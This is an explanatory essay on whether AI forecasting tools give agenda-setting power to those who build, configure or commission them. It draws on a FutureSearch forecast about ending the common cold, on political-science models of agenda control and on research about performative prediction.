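# Do AI forecasting tools concentrate agenda-setting power in those who control them?

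## What AI forecasting tools do and what agenda-setting power is

An AI forecasting tool is a computer system that gives probabilities or scenarios for future events. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Traders use the tools to bet on prediction markets, and their makers also promote them for decisions such as how much to give a charity or what to charge drivers for entering a city centre. Agenda-setting power, an older idea from political science, is the ability to decide which problems and options people in charge consider, as distinct from deciding among them. The question is whether the people who build, configure or commission forecasting tools gain that kind of power.

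### A forecast about the common cold

In 2026 some Silicon Valley philanthropists were backing Intercept, a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting closely, used a tool from the start-up FutureSearch to estimate its chances. Because forecasters need precise questions, he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. His Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that after two minutes the tool had read 16 websites and started three subagents (further instances of the language model, each doing part of the research). After five minutes it returned an answer of 7%, with its reasons and a list of 212 sources. The run cost $8.

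The reasons were sensible. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of research have not produced a vaccine. Intercept's plan puts a product on sale in five to seven years at the earliest, on less than $500 million, which is probably far too little, according to the answer. People may not bother with a regular nasal spray against a mild illness. The United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. A rival tool, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A superforecaster (a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question's wording.

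Most tools work in roughly the same way. A program around the language model, usually called a scaffold, breaks the question into research tasks and hands them to agents that search the web and read what they find. The model then writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. Since the same model can give a different number on each run, builders usually collect several estimates and combine them. FutureSearch keeps this part of its commercial system private, including in its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). But Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, a page that tracks results on FutureSearch's test set of already resolved questions, describes its best entry as an ensemble of agent runs, not a single model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives more detail. In that system, a supervisor agent reconciles the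 differing forecasts for an event, and a statistical correction then adjusts the result.

The best AI forecasting tools of late 2026 are about as good as the best people on standard questions, which have a clear answer within months. In summer 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and bots forecast the same events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). People had taken the top two places in the spring round. Metaculus, which runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every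 individual bot. A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, also shows near-parity, though Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, lists several reasons for caution.

This record supports the 7% less than it may seem to. Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 for another fourteen years, and Astral Codex Ten itself doubts that the tools keep their advantage on long-term questions about whole societies.

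### Five points of control

Somebody made a choice at each of five points of control between Intercept's plans and the 7% figure: choosing the question, defining the outcomes, selecting the evidence, running and averaging the models, and presenting the result. A controller is anyone who builds, configures or commissions the tool and can therefore change its output. In the colds forecast, Alexander controlled the question and FutureSearch controlled most of the later steps.

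Halving colds by 2040 is a demanding target, and Alexander could have picked another. The tool's answer included two possible follow-ups: the chance of a 25% reduction by 2035, and a ranking of Intercept's approaches (nasal sprays, vaccines and cleaner air) by likely impact. The ranking would have led a donor to think about how to go ahead with the project, not whether to drop it. Nobody asked what a larger budget would do, although the money was too small according to the answer. Someone who hears "7%" learns that Intercept is a long shot, but might learn that it is underfunded if they also heard how the odds change at $5 billion.

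Once the question exists, somebody has to decide what would count as a yes. Alexander's essay moves between a halving of colds and a halving of US respiratory infections, which also include influenza. A halving of colds is itself ambiguous. If most people catch two or three a year, the number of colds could halve while nearly everyone still catches one, so the answer can depend on whether infections or infected people are counted. The baseline matters too, because pandemic behaviour distorted the years from 2020 onwards. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the manual for the tool's programming interface, recommends but does not require that users supply exact rules for settling the question, and warns that clauses which look like boilerplate often decide the outcome.

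The search agents then choose what to read, but users can steer them by attaching background text to each request, including instructions about sources. The manual's example tells the agents to concentrate on EU regulatory and diplomatic sources. Agents told to prefer Intercept's publications would have found its roadmap first, while agents told to prefer clinical trials would have given more space to a 2025 randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet light, which found no significant reduction in infections. Background facts can change an answer just as much. In one of the manual's examples, a question about subscriber numbers, asked without context, returned a range of 660 to 22,000. Adding two sentences about the business narrowed it to between 1,900 and 2,480. The facts in those sentences are not on the web, so the tool has to accept them unchecked.

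The choices made in running the models and combining their forecasts are the least visible. Every model follows written instructions, which can push its forecasts in one direction. Metaculus has published the prompt for its own bots, which includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is good general advice, but it would lower the estimated odds of success for almost any ambitious project, including Intercept. The method of combining estimates also affects the result. Suppose five runs on the colds question gave 3%, 5%, 7%, 8% and 30%. The median, which Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions, is 7%, while the mean is 10.6%.

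Statistical corrections can shift the number further. *AIA Forecaster* ends with one called Platt scaling, which takes the raw probability *p* and replaces it with *p′*, where

log(*p′*/(1 − *p′*)) = *a* · log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*.

The builder fits *a* and *b* on past questions so that the corrected forecasts are better calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen closer to 30% of the time. An *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a raw 7% becomes about 2%. The correction may well improve accuracy on average, but a user who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the forecast was changed.

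FutureSearch's *World Modeling* describes a further adjustment, on by default, that reconciles each answer with a common view of the causes underlying related questions. It draws on the user's own earlier forecasts and everyone's published ones, including the firm's research on AI companies. The step is useful because without it the same question can get a different number an hour later, but it also means the firm's published views can influence other people's answers. Users can switch it off, but on a team account only the owner can change the team's default, which gives the owner some control over every colleague's forecasts.

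Presentation is the last step. The same research could have yielded a distribution in place of a yes-or-no probability: say, that colds will most likely fall by a tenth, with one chance in fourteen of a fall of more than half. This is the same belief, and it sounds like modest progress where "7%" sounds like failure. The manual in fact advises users to ask for a quantity or a date instead of a cutoff, because the full range answers every cutoff at once. It also limits yes-or-no probabilities to between 3 and 97, so that an event with one chance in a thousand would appear as 3%. (The limit may be recent or may not apply everywhere, since Alexander got a 1% from the firm's tool on another question.)

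### Three forms of forecast

The 7% is a single-point forecast: one number, or one expected outcome, given as the answer. It folds together every way the next fourteen years might go. A conditional forecast separates some of them by estimating what happens if a given action or event occurs. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the tool forecasts the outcome twice, once for a world where the condition holds and once for a world where it does not, and that the unconditional figure is a blend of the two. In symbols, for an outcome *Y* and a condition *C*,

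P(*Y*) = P(*Y* | *C*) · P(*C*) + P(*Y* | not *C*) · P(not *C*).

In the colds case, suppose *C* is a law that requires clean-air systems in schools and offices, and that it has a 10% chance of passing. Suppose also that colds have a 25% chance of halving with the law and a 5% chance without it. The blended forecast is still 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.07, or 7%, but the conditional forecasts show that passing the law would make halving five times as likely. A legislator who sees only the blended forecast has no reason to consider the law.

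Conditional forecasts can mislead decision-makers because they may reflect correlation rather than causation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Somebody choosing how to act needs a causal forecast, which isolates what the choice itself would change, and FutureSearch has a separate function for decisions that tries to provide one. AI systems have also been less accurate on conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the experts he spoke to in late 2026 thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

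A scenario set presents several distinct futures side by side, with or without probabilities. For colds, it might describe one world where an effective spray exists but few people use it, another where building codes bring in cleaner air, and a third where a new virus undoes the gains. Nobody can mark such a set right or wrong as they can a probability. Harford attributes much of its value to the exercise itself, which brings experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way. de Neufville (2026), writing as a forecaster, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of one outcome on its own, and need to explore many alternatives and what would make each more or less likely. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in tools that promise this kind of exploration, but forecasters have long made the same complaint.

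### Power over what gets considered

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic statement of agenda-setting power in *The Semisovereign People* (1960): "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He argued that politics consists of conflicts, that there are always far more possible conflicts than a society can take up, and that whoever chooses among them determines who can win.

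Two years later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize how their colleagues measured power, which was usually by looking at open decisions and recording whose side won. "Two Faces of Power" (1962) argues that this method misses a second face of power, which a person or group exercises by keeping debate to issues that do not threaten them. The issues they keep out never come to a vote, so there is no result to record. In the paper's example, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, or he may have concluded that nobody would support him or that the procedure would block his proposal. The last two explanations are forecasts. In both, the professor drops the proposal because he predicts that it will fail, without anyone forbidding it.

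John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with officials, congressional staff and others in Washington about health and transport policy. It distinguished narrowing all conceivable subjects to the few that officials attend to from narrowing all conceivable responses to the few that they seriously consider. Kingdon found that presidents, members of Congress and other visible figures do most to shape the list of subjects, while specialists such as researchers, career officials and staff do most to shape the list of responses. Proposals survive among the specialists if they look technically feasible, fit prevailing values, and seem able to get past future constraints such as the budget and public acceptance. Judging whether a proposal can get past those constraints requires prediction, and the colds answer included such predictions when it pointed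 to low uptake of sprays and the cost of refitting buildings.

All three works describe people in human institutions decades before language models. Their definition still applies to forecasting tools because it concerns the narrowing of options, whoever or whatever does it. Their findings apply less well, since Washington specialists could narrow the options because officials knew and relied on them. We would need evidence to tell whether officials would give a tool the same standing.

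FutureSearch's decision function forecasts the outcome under each of 2 to 50 options that the user types in. One example in the manual compares four options for charging drivers to enter central Chicago: no charge, $9 a trip, $15 a trip, and $9 at peak hours only. The median forecasts are that traffic entering the zone would fall by 0%, 12.5%, 17.8% and 7% respectively. The tool gives no forecast for running more frequent buses, because that option wasn't on the list. The user's list therefore fixes the option space, the set of possible actions that a decision-maker actually weighs. An alderman could dispute all four forecasts without changing which options are considered.

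### Relying on a judgement one cannot check

A forecast has this effect only on people who believe it, and they usually believe it on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence, which means relying on another's judgement for beliefs that one cannot check oneself. His 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence" rejects the ideal of the thinker who accepts nothing without seeing the evidence. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the studies and could not assess them if they did. Hardwig argues that their belief can still be rational, because good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe a claim is itself a good reason to believe it. Insisting on one's own amateur verdict would be less rational. Scientists also depend on one another in this way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced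 the result alone.

Hardwig was writing about human experts, and his argument applies only partly to a forecasting tool. He asks for a reason to trust a source whose workings the user cannot see. The tournament record gives such a reason on standard questions, but a much weaker one on a question like the one about colds. Users can open the 212 sources and test the stated reasons, but they cannot see which instructions, averages and corrections produced the number. Other things besides an expert's good reasons can also shape what reaches the layperson. Hardwig's smoker depends on medical researchers, while Alexander depended on both FutureSearch's research and its choices about how to turn that research into a figure.

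Dependence can also be partial. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, with technical checks on data centres to enforce it. His movement had just committed money and effort to this cause. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He admitted the forecasts shook him, but he decided that the question lay outside what the tools are good at and did not give up on the treaty. He already had a well-formed view to weigh against the forecasts, which a programme officer with forty proposals to sort through by Friday would often lack.

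### The question stated precisely

Agenda-setting power is the power to determine which options decision-makers consider, rather than which one they choose. If a foundation's trustees see that a tool scored Intercept at 7% and turn it down, they have made a decision, perhaps a good one. If their staff drop every proposal that the tool scores below 10%, someone else has set the trustees' agenda, and the trustees may not know that Intercept applied.

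Several people or companies could hold that power, and their interests differ, so saying that "AI" or "the forecaster" gains power doesn't identify who gains it. FutureSearch sets the default instructions and corrections, and a separate company may have trained the underlying language model. The owner of a team account can change the defaults for everyone in an organisation. The employee who types the question picks the threshold and lists the options, and a manager may have told the employee what to ask.

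Whether any of them gains power also depends on the arrangement the tool replaces. Alexander notes that before AI forecasters, getting a forecast at the level of the best people meant hiring a team for thousands of dollars and waiting weeks, or finding a prediction market that covered the subject. For his question about colds, the realistic alternative was no forecast at all, so a private citizen with $8 has gained something. But if a finance ministry swaps twenty analysts who argue with one another for a single subscription, fewer people can propose an option or notice when one is missing. In this report, power over the agenda is more concentrated when fewer separate parties can remove an option from consideration and the others are less able to see the removal and reverse it.

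## The view that whoever controls the forecast sets the agenda

On one view, whoever controls a forecast makes much of the decision before the decision-maker sees any options. A minister or donor who accepts a forecast will find some options pointless and others urgent, and will leave the pointless ones off the list. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes the boldest case for this view in her book *Prophecy* (2026). Economists and political scientists, mostly writing long before AI forecasting tools existed, worked out mechanisms that would make her case precise, and their models also show when this power disappears.

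### Predictions as veiled commands

Véliz starts from J. L. Austin, who argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use sentences to act as well as to describe, and called these acts speech acts. A registrar who pronounces a couple married changes their legal status, and a parent who tells a child to clean a room gives an order. In *The best books on Prophecy*, an interview with Warburton, Véliz says that predictions sound like descriptions but are "closer to veiled commands". Somebody who announces that computer scientists will soon have no jobs is in effect telling students to choose another subject. Véliz applies the idea even to the weather, saying in McBrien, Véliz and Patja's podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026) that telling someone it will rain tomorrow really means "take your umbrella".

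Véliz often returns to the technology executive who has a product to sell and declares that everybody will soon use AI for everything. Listeners who believe the prediction buy the product, which makes the prediction come true. One of her older cases is the astrologer of King Louis XI of France, whom the king had decided to kill. As she tells it in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, the king first asked the astrologer how long he would live, and he answered that he would die three days before His Majesty. The king never gave the signal to kill him. The astrologer had no formal power, but he took an option away from the king by forecasting what would follow from it.

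Such forecasts can be hard to prove wrong. *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (Véliz, 2026) gives the example of hiring software that scores an applicant as unemployable. If most employers use similar software, the applicant never gets a job and the score looks accurate. Nobody can tell whether the applicant would have done well, because no employer collected the data. The same could happen to Intercept, the project against the common cold. If donors walk away because a tool gave it a 7% chance, it will fail, and the forecast will look about right.

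In September 2026, after another round of alarming predictions from technology executives, Véliz (2026) urged readers of *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* to question the framework as well as the numbers. "We shouldn't allow tech people to set the agenda," she writes, adding that they should not choose the questions either. In her view, people should ask what the goal of an AI race is before they ask who will win it. This is close to Schattschneider's point about defining the alternatives.

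Véliz's best example of a forecast that controls an agenda comes from British legal insurance. She says insurers pay for a case only if they think it has at least a 51% chance of winning, so a claimant with a strong grievance and a 45% chance may never reach a judge. Wrongdoers can work this out, and they need only make a lawsuit slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. The insurer's forecast then settles the matter without a court ruling. A foundation's 10% cutoff works in the same way.

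Most of Véliz's cases involve executives with something to sell or software that scores individuals, and a tool that returns 7% for Intercept is different. FutureSearch sells forecasts whether or not colds decline, so it has no obvious reason to bias this one. Her argument is stronger when whoever controls the tool cares about the answer, as a charity would if it ran the tool on its own project and chose the sources.

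### Approving what one cannot check

Véliz explains people's obedience to forecasts largely through psychology. She tells Warburton that people consult prophets out of fear, and that asking an expert what to do puts them "in a position of submission". Economists have an explanation that applies even to a calm decision-maker. *Formal and Real Authority* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Someone can hold one without the other because real authority depends on information.

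In their model, a boss and a subordinate face a set of possible projects, some of them very bad, and neither can tell the projects apart without effort. The boss has the right to choose. If she has learned what each project would yield, she picks her favourite. If she has not, and the subordinate has, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because picking one herself risks something worse. Write *E* for the probability that the boss is informed and *e* for the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate then decides in practice with probability

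(1 − *E*) · *e*.

Suppose the subordinate is informed 80% of the time. If his boss studies half of her decisions, he has real control of 40% of them. If overwork cuts the share she studies to a tenth, he controls 72%, although her job description is unchanged. Aghion and Tirole single out overload as a cause of lost control, and note that an overloaded boss endorses many projects that are not the best for her.

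A superior can still reasonably rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal, because she expects it to beat her own guess. How much she loses depends on how often their interests coincide. She may even gain from giving up control, since a subordinate who expects to get his way has more reason to look for good projects.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in organisations, and their subordinate has his own preferences. With a forecasting tool, the relevant preferences are those of whoever controls it. Their account of the information gap applies well to forecasting tools. The trustees of a foundation can reject any recommendation, but if they have an hour for forty proposals and each arrives with a probability and a page of reasons, they will probably approve most of the recommendations. Their model can also support the opposite conclusion, because a trustee who spends $8 to run the tool herself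 raises *E* and so takes back some control.

### How a forecast of inaction changes a vote

Rubber-stamping requires a decision-maker who does not know which option is best. A forecast can also give whoever controls it power over people who know exactly what they want, by changing what they expect to happen if they refuse. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) supplied the model that political scientists still use for this kind of power. In the model, an agenda setter makes a proposal that voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, a default takes effect.

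Say a school board wants as large a budget as it can get, and the voter whose support it needs would like to spend 40 (in millions of dollars). She dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little, so she cares only about the distance from 40. If a "no" vote leaves spending at 20, she ends up 20 away from her ideal. She will therefore accept any budget up to 60, which is also 20 away, and the board proposes 60. Now a forecast convinces her that a "no" vote would leave the schools with nothing, perhaps because a state grant is about to lapse. Rejection would put her 40 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 80. For an ideal point *v* and an expected default *d* below it, the highest budget that passes is

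2*v* − *d*.

If the forecast lowers the default the voter expects by a dollar, the board can pass a budget one dollar larger. This holds even if the forecast never mentions the budget and the voter's preferences stay the same. If the forecast was wrong and a "no" would have left spending at 20, she has voted for an outcome twice as far from her ideal as the one she rejected.

The forecast can change her vote even if she doesn't fully believe it. Suppose she thinks it is right with probability *w*, and that otherwise the default is 20. Her expected distance after a "no" vote is 40*w* + 20(1 − *w*), so the most she will accept is 60 + 20*w*. She will accept a budget of 70 if *w* is at least one half. A board that only wanted 50 gains nothing from the forecast, since 50 would have passed anyway.

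Oregon provides some evidence that defaults matter this much in practice. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The finding shows that voters respond to the default. But Oregon changed the real default by law, so the finding doesn't show whether a forecaster could change what voters believe the default to be.

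That is probably easier where no law fixes the default. Lupia (1992), in a model of referendums, assumes that voters know more about the status quo than about a new proposal. This is sensible for this year's school budget, but much less so for pensions, climate policy or a pandemic, where "doing nothing" means letting events run for years and only a forecast can describe the result. Voters in Lupia's model do have a defence, because they can learn something about an unfamiliar proposal from who endorses it. A voter who knew that the school board had commissioned the forecast of zero would presumably trust it less.

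The Romer and Rosenthal result also depends on the take-it-or-leave-it rule. If anyone could offer an amendment, somebody would propose 40, the voter's preferred budget, and her fear of the default would no longer matter. A setter who can make repeated proposals doesn't need the forecast either when policies can vary in many ways, as they do when a legislature divides money among districts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even with sophisticated voters, if each proposal is put against whatever the previous vote left in place. This would not hold for the single school budget, where no proposal could beat 40 once the voters had reached it. So a frightening forecast of inaction helps a setter most when she controls the options but has only one chance to make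 an offer.

### Measuring the power to steer

The school-board model has one voter and one forecast. Vendors of forecasting tools serve many users at once, and computer scientists have proposed a way to measure the influence of a firm in that position. They call a prediction performative when it changes the thing it predicts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

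*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) · Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))],

where the sum runs over every participant *u* in a population *U*. The set *F* contains the changes the firm could make to its predictions. For each participant, *z*(*u*) is the data that describe them now, *z*_f(*u*) is what those data would become if the firm made change *f*, and "dist" measures how far apart the two are. E is the expected value, and "sup" picks out the change with the largest effect. In words, *P* is the most that the firm could move people, on average, by changing its predictions.

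Suppose ten foundations would each give Intercept $1 million under a forecasting tool's present settings. The vendor could switch the tool to several other sets of instructions, and the harshest would lead four of the foundations to give nothing. The average change is $0.4 million per foundation, and if no other setting would change the grants more, that is the vendor's performative power over them. The vendor has this power even if it never changes the settings.

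A firm with more performative power can also profit from it in ways that other firms cannot. A firm can predict people's behaviour more accurately by learning how they behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the accuracy a firm can gain by steering is at most a fixed multiple of *P*. So a firm with no performative power cannot improve its predictions by steering people, much as a small farmer cannot change the market price of wheat.

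They then use a simple market to see what raises and lowers *P*. Its participants change themselves, at some cost, to win a favourable prediction, as video makers do to please a recommendation algorithm. A monopolist has the most power, especially if it can tailor predictions to each person. Even so, its power has a ceiling:

*P* ≤ 2*L* · Δγ, with Δγ = max(0, γ − β).

Here γ is what a favourable prediction is worth to a participant, β is what the best alternative is worth, and *L* converts the cost of changing into the distance that "dist" measures. Nobody will accept a higher cost of adapting to the firm than they stand to gain over the alternative, so a good enough alternative reduces *P* to zero. Competition can do the same. Suppose two rivals offer identical services, each sets a minimum standard, and participants go wherever it is easier to qualify. The firms undercut each other until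 both reach the lowest standard at which they don't lose money. If one then becomes stricter, people move to the other without changing anything about themselves, so neither firm has any power. But firms that collude can combine their power and act like a monopolist.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern partly anticipated this view in 1928. He recognised that a monopoly forecast influences the economy differently from several competing ones, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. They give the modern example of a traffic app that millions of drivers use. Its predictions shape the traffic, and the effect would shrink if a rival took some of its users.

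Competition among forecasting tools would probably protect people less than it does in the two-firm model, where the people a firm judges are also its customers and leave if it judges them harshly. Intercept can't leave, because the donor picks the tool. The donor may well switch to a more accurate tool, but has no reason to look for one more favorable to Intercept. Véliz's job applicant is in the same position, since the employer buys the software. Competition therefore does more to limit a vendor's power over its users than over the people and projects that the forecasts are about.

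Another advantage of performative power is that researchers can estimate it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with Google and a rival price-comparison site. In online experiments, consistently moving the top search result down cut its traffic by up to 66%. They assume that Google supplies 80% of the site's search visitors, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect in those positions is 80% of the maximum. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, so Google could redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic. The figure is high because Google has both a large market share and a large effect on each user. By contrast, a forecasting tool used by 80% of finance ministries that changed one in twenty of their decisions would affect only 4% of decisions.

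### What the argument takes for granted

Taken together, these arguments support the view only if four premises hold:

1. Decision-makers follow the forecast, at least far enough to change what they will accept.
2. Whoever controls the forecast also frames the options, or works with someone who does.
3. Decision-makers have few independent sources to compare it with.
4. Nobody notices if the forecast is slanted.

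The school budget shows what happens when each one fails. If the voter ignores the forecast, the board can get no more than 60. Experiments can measure how far real decision-makers follow an AI's predictions. If somebody else can put a budget of 40 on the ballot, the board loses its advantage however bleak the forecast. If a second forecaster says that a "no" vote would leave spending at 20 and the voter trusts both equally, the board can get up to 70, or 60 if she concludes that the first forecaster was wrong. But two forecasters who rely on the same evidence may well make the same mistake.

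Slant is the hardest to detect, and the budget model helps to explain why. If voters believe the forecast that a "no" vote would bring a budget of zero, they pass the budget of 80, and nobody sees what a "no" vote would have brought. The board can make the same threat next year, with no failed forecast on its record. A vendor that answers thousands of questions faces more scrutiny, because many of its forecasts can be checked whatever its users do. But a forecaster can still slant a few important answers and keep a good overall record.

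### Sincere warnings

In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), a sceptical review of Véliz's book, Martin Cohen first objects to her claim that statements about the future are never facts. He replies that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and the sun will rise in the east. He may be right, though philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether statements about an open future can already be true. The view that forecasts set agendas does not depend on the answer, because a school board can frighten voters with a true forecast as well as a false one.

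Cohen's other, more serious complaint is that Véliz counts even sincere predictions, including scientific ones, as "power moves" when they influence what people do. Suppose a hydrologist says that the river will flood on Thursday, the town evacuates, and the river floods. On Véliz's account, the hydrologist has issued a veiled command and the townspeople have obeyed it, but few of them would feel dominated. Cohen also thinks that her advice to enjoy missing out on the prophets' tricks would be no use to people trying to stop a bombing campaign or protect a forest, who need to think about the future and need power to change it. This is a little unfair to Véliz, who also tells readers to defy predictions and build the future they want, though they would still have to decide which forecasts to act on.

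Véliz has a partial answer. When McBrien asked why people couldn't both predict and prepare, she said she encourages both and checks her weather app every day. She objects mainly to predictions about people, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but people change their behaviour when they hear a prediction. In a conversation with Caroline Green in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she also accepts predictions about whole populations for purposes such as public health, but opposes those that decide an individual's fate.

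These distinctions don't fit policy forecasts very well. The 7% figure has no effect on cold viruses, but it does influence donors, and the chance of halving colds depends on both the viruses and the donors. The umbrella example is another problem for her view. If a rain forecast is a veiled command but harmless, then calling something a veiled command doesn't tell us whether to worry about it.

A command tells people what to do whatever their own aims are, while a warning gives them a reason to act that depends on those aims. If two people hear that it will rain, one may cancel a picnic and the other may leave the garden unwatered. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as getting someone to fetch an umbrella. Véliz tends to conflate the two, which makes all influence look like an order.

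The hydrologist and the school board both move people with a forecast, and both may be telling the truth, but they differ in how free they are to forecast something else. If *F* includes every forecast the hydrologist could issue, she has enormous performative power, since she could empty the town with a lie. If *F* includes only the forecasts she could issue without losing the town's trust, she has very little, because by Friday everyone will know whether the river flooded. Performative power over this narrower *F* is the better test of whether a forecaster dominates anyone.

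Someone forecasting colds in 2040 can choose from a much wider range of plausible figures. The superforecaster who considered Alexander's question gave a range of 5 to 10%, so a tool could plausibly return either figure. Foundation staff who drop everything below 10% would reject Intercept at 5% and pass it on to the trustees at 10%. Even in 2040, nobody will know which figure was better, because a single outcome cannot distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one.

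## The view that cheap AI forecasts spread the power

The school board could get a budget of $80 million from a voter who wanted $40 million because she had no other forecast of what a "no" vote would bring. Suppose a local journalist asks a forecasting tool how likely the state grant is to lapse this year. The question will have a clear answer within months, so it is the kind on which the tools match the best human forecasters. If the tool returns 10% and the voter believes it, she expects a "no" vote to leave spending $22 million away from her ideal on average (a 10% chance of being $40 million away and a 90% chance of being $20 million away), so she will accept a budget of at most $62 million. A forecast that cost the journalist a few dollars has reduced the budget the board can get by $18 million.

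Alexander and several others think cheap forecasts could spread agenda-setting power widely. Officials and companies will keep their forecasters, but the people they want to persuade will have forecasters too.

### The price of a question

Hiring human superforecasters took a lot of effort, as well as a fee and a wait of several weeks. Alexander recalls in the Astral Codex Ten essay that clients had to find them, usually through a company, negotiate at length what the question meant, and then convince colleagues that the answer was worth something. He estimates that a question like the one about colds would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. So only a few institutions paid for such forecasts, and only on a few questions. AI companies were among these institutions. FutureSearch's chief executive, Schwarz (2026), says in the interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that OpenAI hired superforecasters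 to evaluate the release of GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind later did the same for Gemini.

Schwarz, who sells forecasts, puts the price of a good one at a dollar or two, although the one about colds cost $8. At $2 each, the $20,000 that once bought a single answer now buys 10,000. This changes what people ask as well as who can ask. A donor who can afford only one question has to choose it before learning anything, and will probably pick something already under discussion. A donor who can afford thousands can also ask about options that look unpromising, such as giving Intercept ten times as much money.

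Someone with no budget can use an ordinary chatbot, which Alexander thinks is only about six months behind the specialised tools. He also expects people to take a machine's forecasts more seriously than a person's. Someone who scoffs when a person gives a candidate an 11% chance, because nobody could know that so precisely, may accept the same figure from an AI. Because the tools are standard products, a small party that could never hire the finance ministry's forecasters can run the same tool as the ministry and cite it with the same authority.

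### Forecasts in place of opinions

Most chatbots decline to tell people how to vote. Alexander thinks this is mostly right, but he expects it to become harder to sustain as people hand over more of their thinking to AI. If nobody plans for that, he fears, chatbots will end up with the opinions of the companies that build them, the governments that regulate them, or the crowds that can punish them. He suggests in the Astral Codex Ten essay that forecasting could become "the opinion layer of AI". If a voter asked whom to choose in the next presidential election, the chatbot would describe what a Vance or a Newsom administration would probably bring, then discuss which she would prefer, without recommending either.

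The voter decides what she values, and the chatbot forecasts what each candidate's policies would do. Anyone can test a forecasting method on questions that have since been settled, but nobody can test a recommendation this way. The voter can also ask about issues the campaigns ignore, such as what would happen to rents under each candidate if neither talks about housing.

The tools' record on short-term events is weak evidence on such questions, though. The effect of a presidency on the economy takes years to play out, and isolating it requires a causal forecast. Alexander explains that a tool might make one by forecasting the economy under every combination of the relevant conditions, such as whether a recession or a war had already begun, and then comparing combinations that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast.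 At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to find out with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what it causes. An AI that does well in the game might still do badly on elections, which nobody can replay.

Even if causal forecasts were perfect, somebody would still have to choose which consequences to describe. A chatbot that compared two candidates on growth and unemployment would leave a voter with a different impression from one that compared them on deportations and carbon emissions, even if every probability was right. The voter can ask about other consequences, but only if she thinks of them.

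### A market price as the common reference

Different tools may also disagree. A company might bias its AI, a government might impose a bias on the AIs in its country, or the training text might introduce an unintended one. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposes prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. If one company's AI is biased, other AIs can win money by trading against it, and everyone can see which AI wins. People who trust no AI can use the market price.

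Markets have been too small to do this on most questions. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a town's bus lane opens on time trades at 40 cents, and a careful researcher would put the chance at 60%. If only 50 contracts are for sale at that price, the expected profit is 50 × $0.20, or $10. No human expert would research the question for $10, but an AI that costs $2 to run could. Alexander therefore imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on each question, with ordinary people able to submit their own questions.

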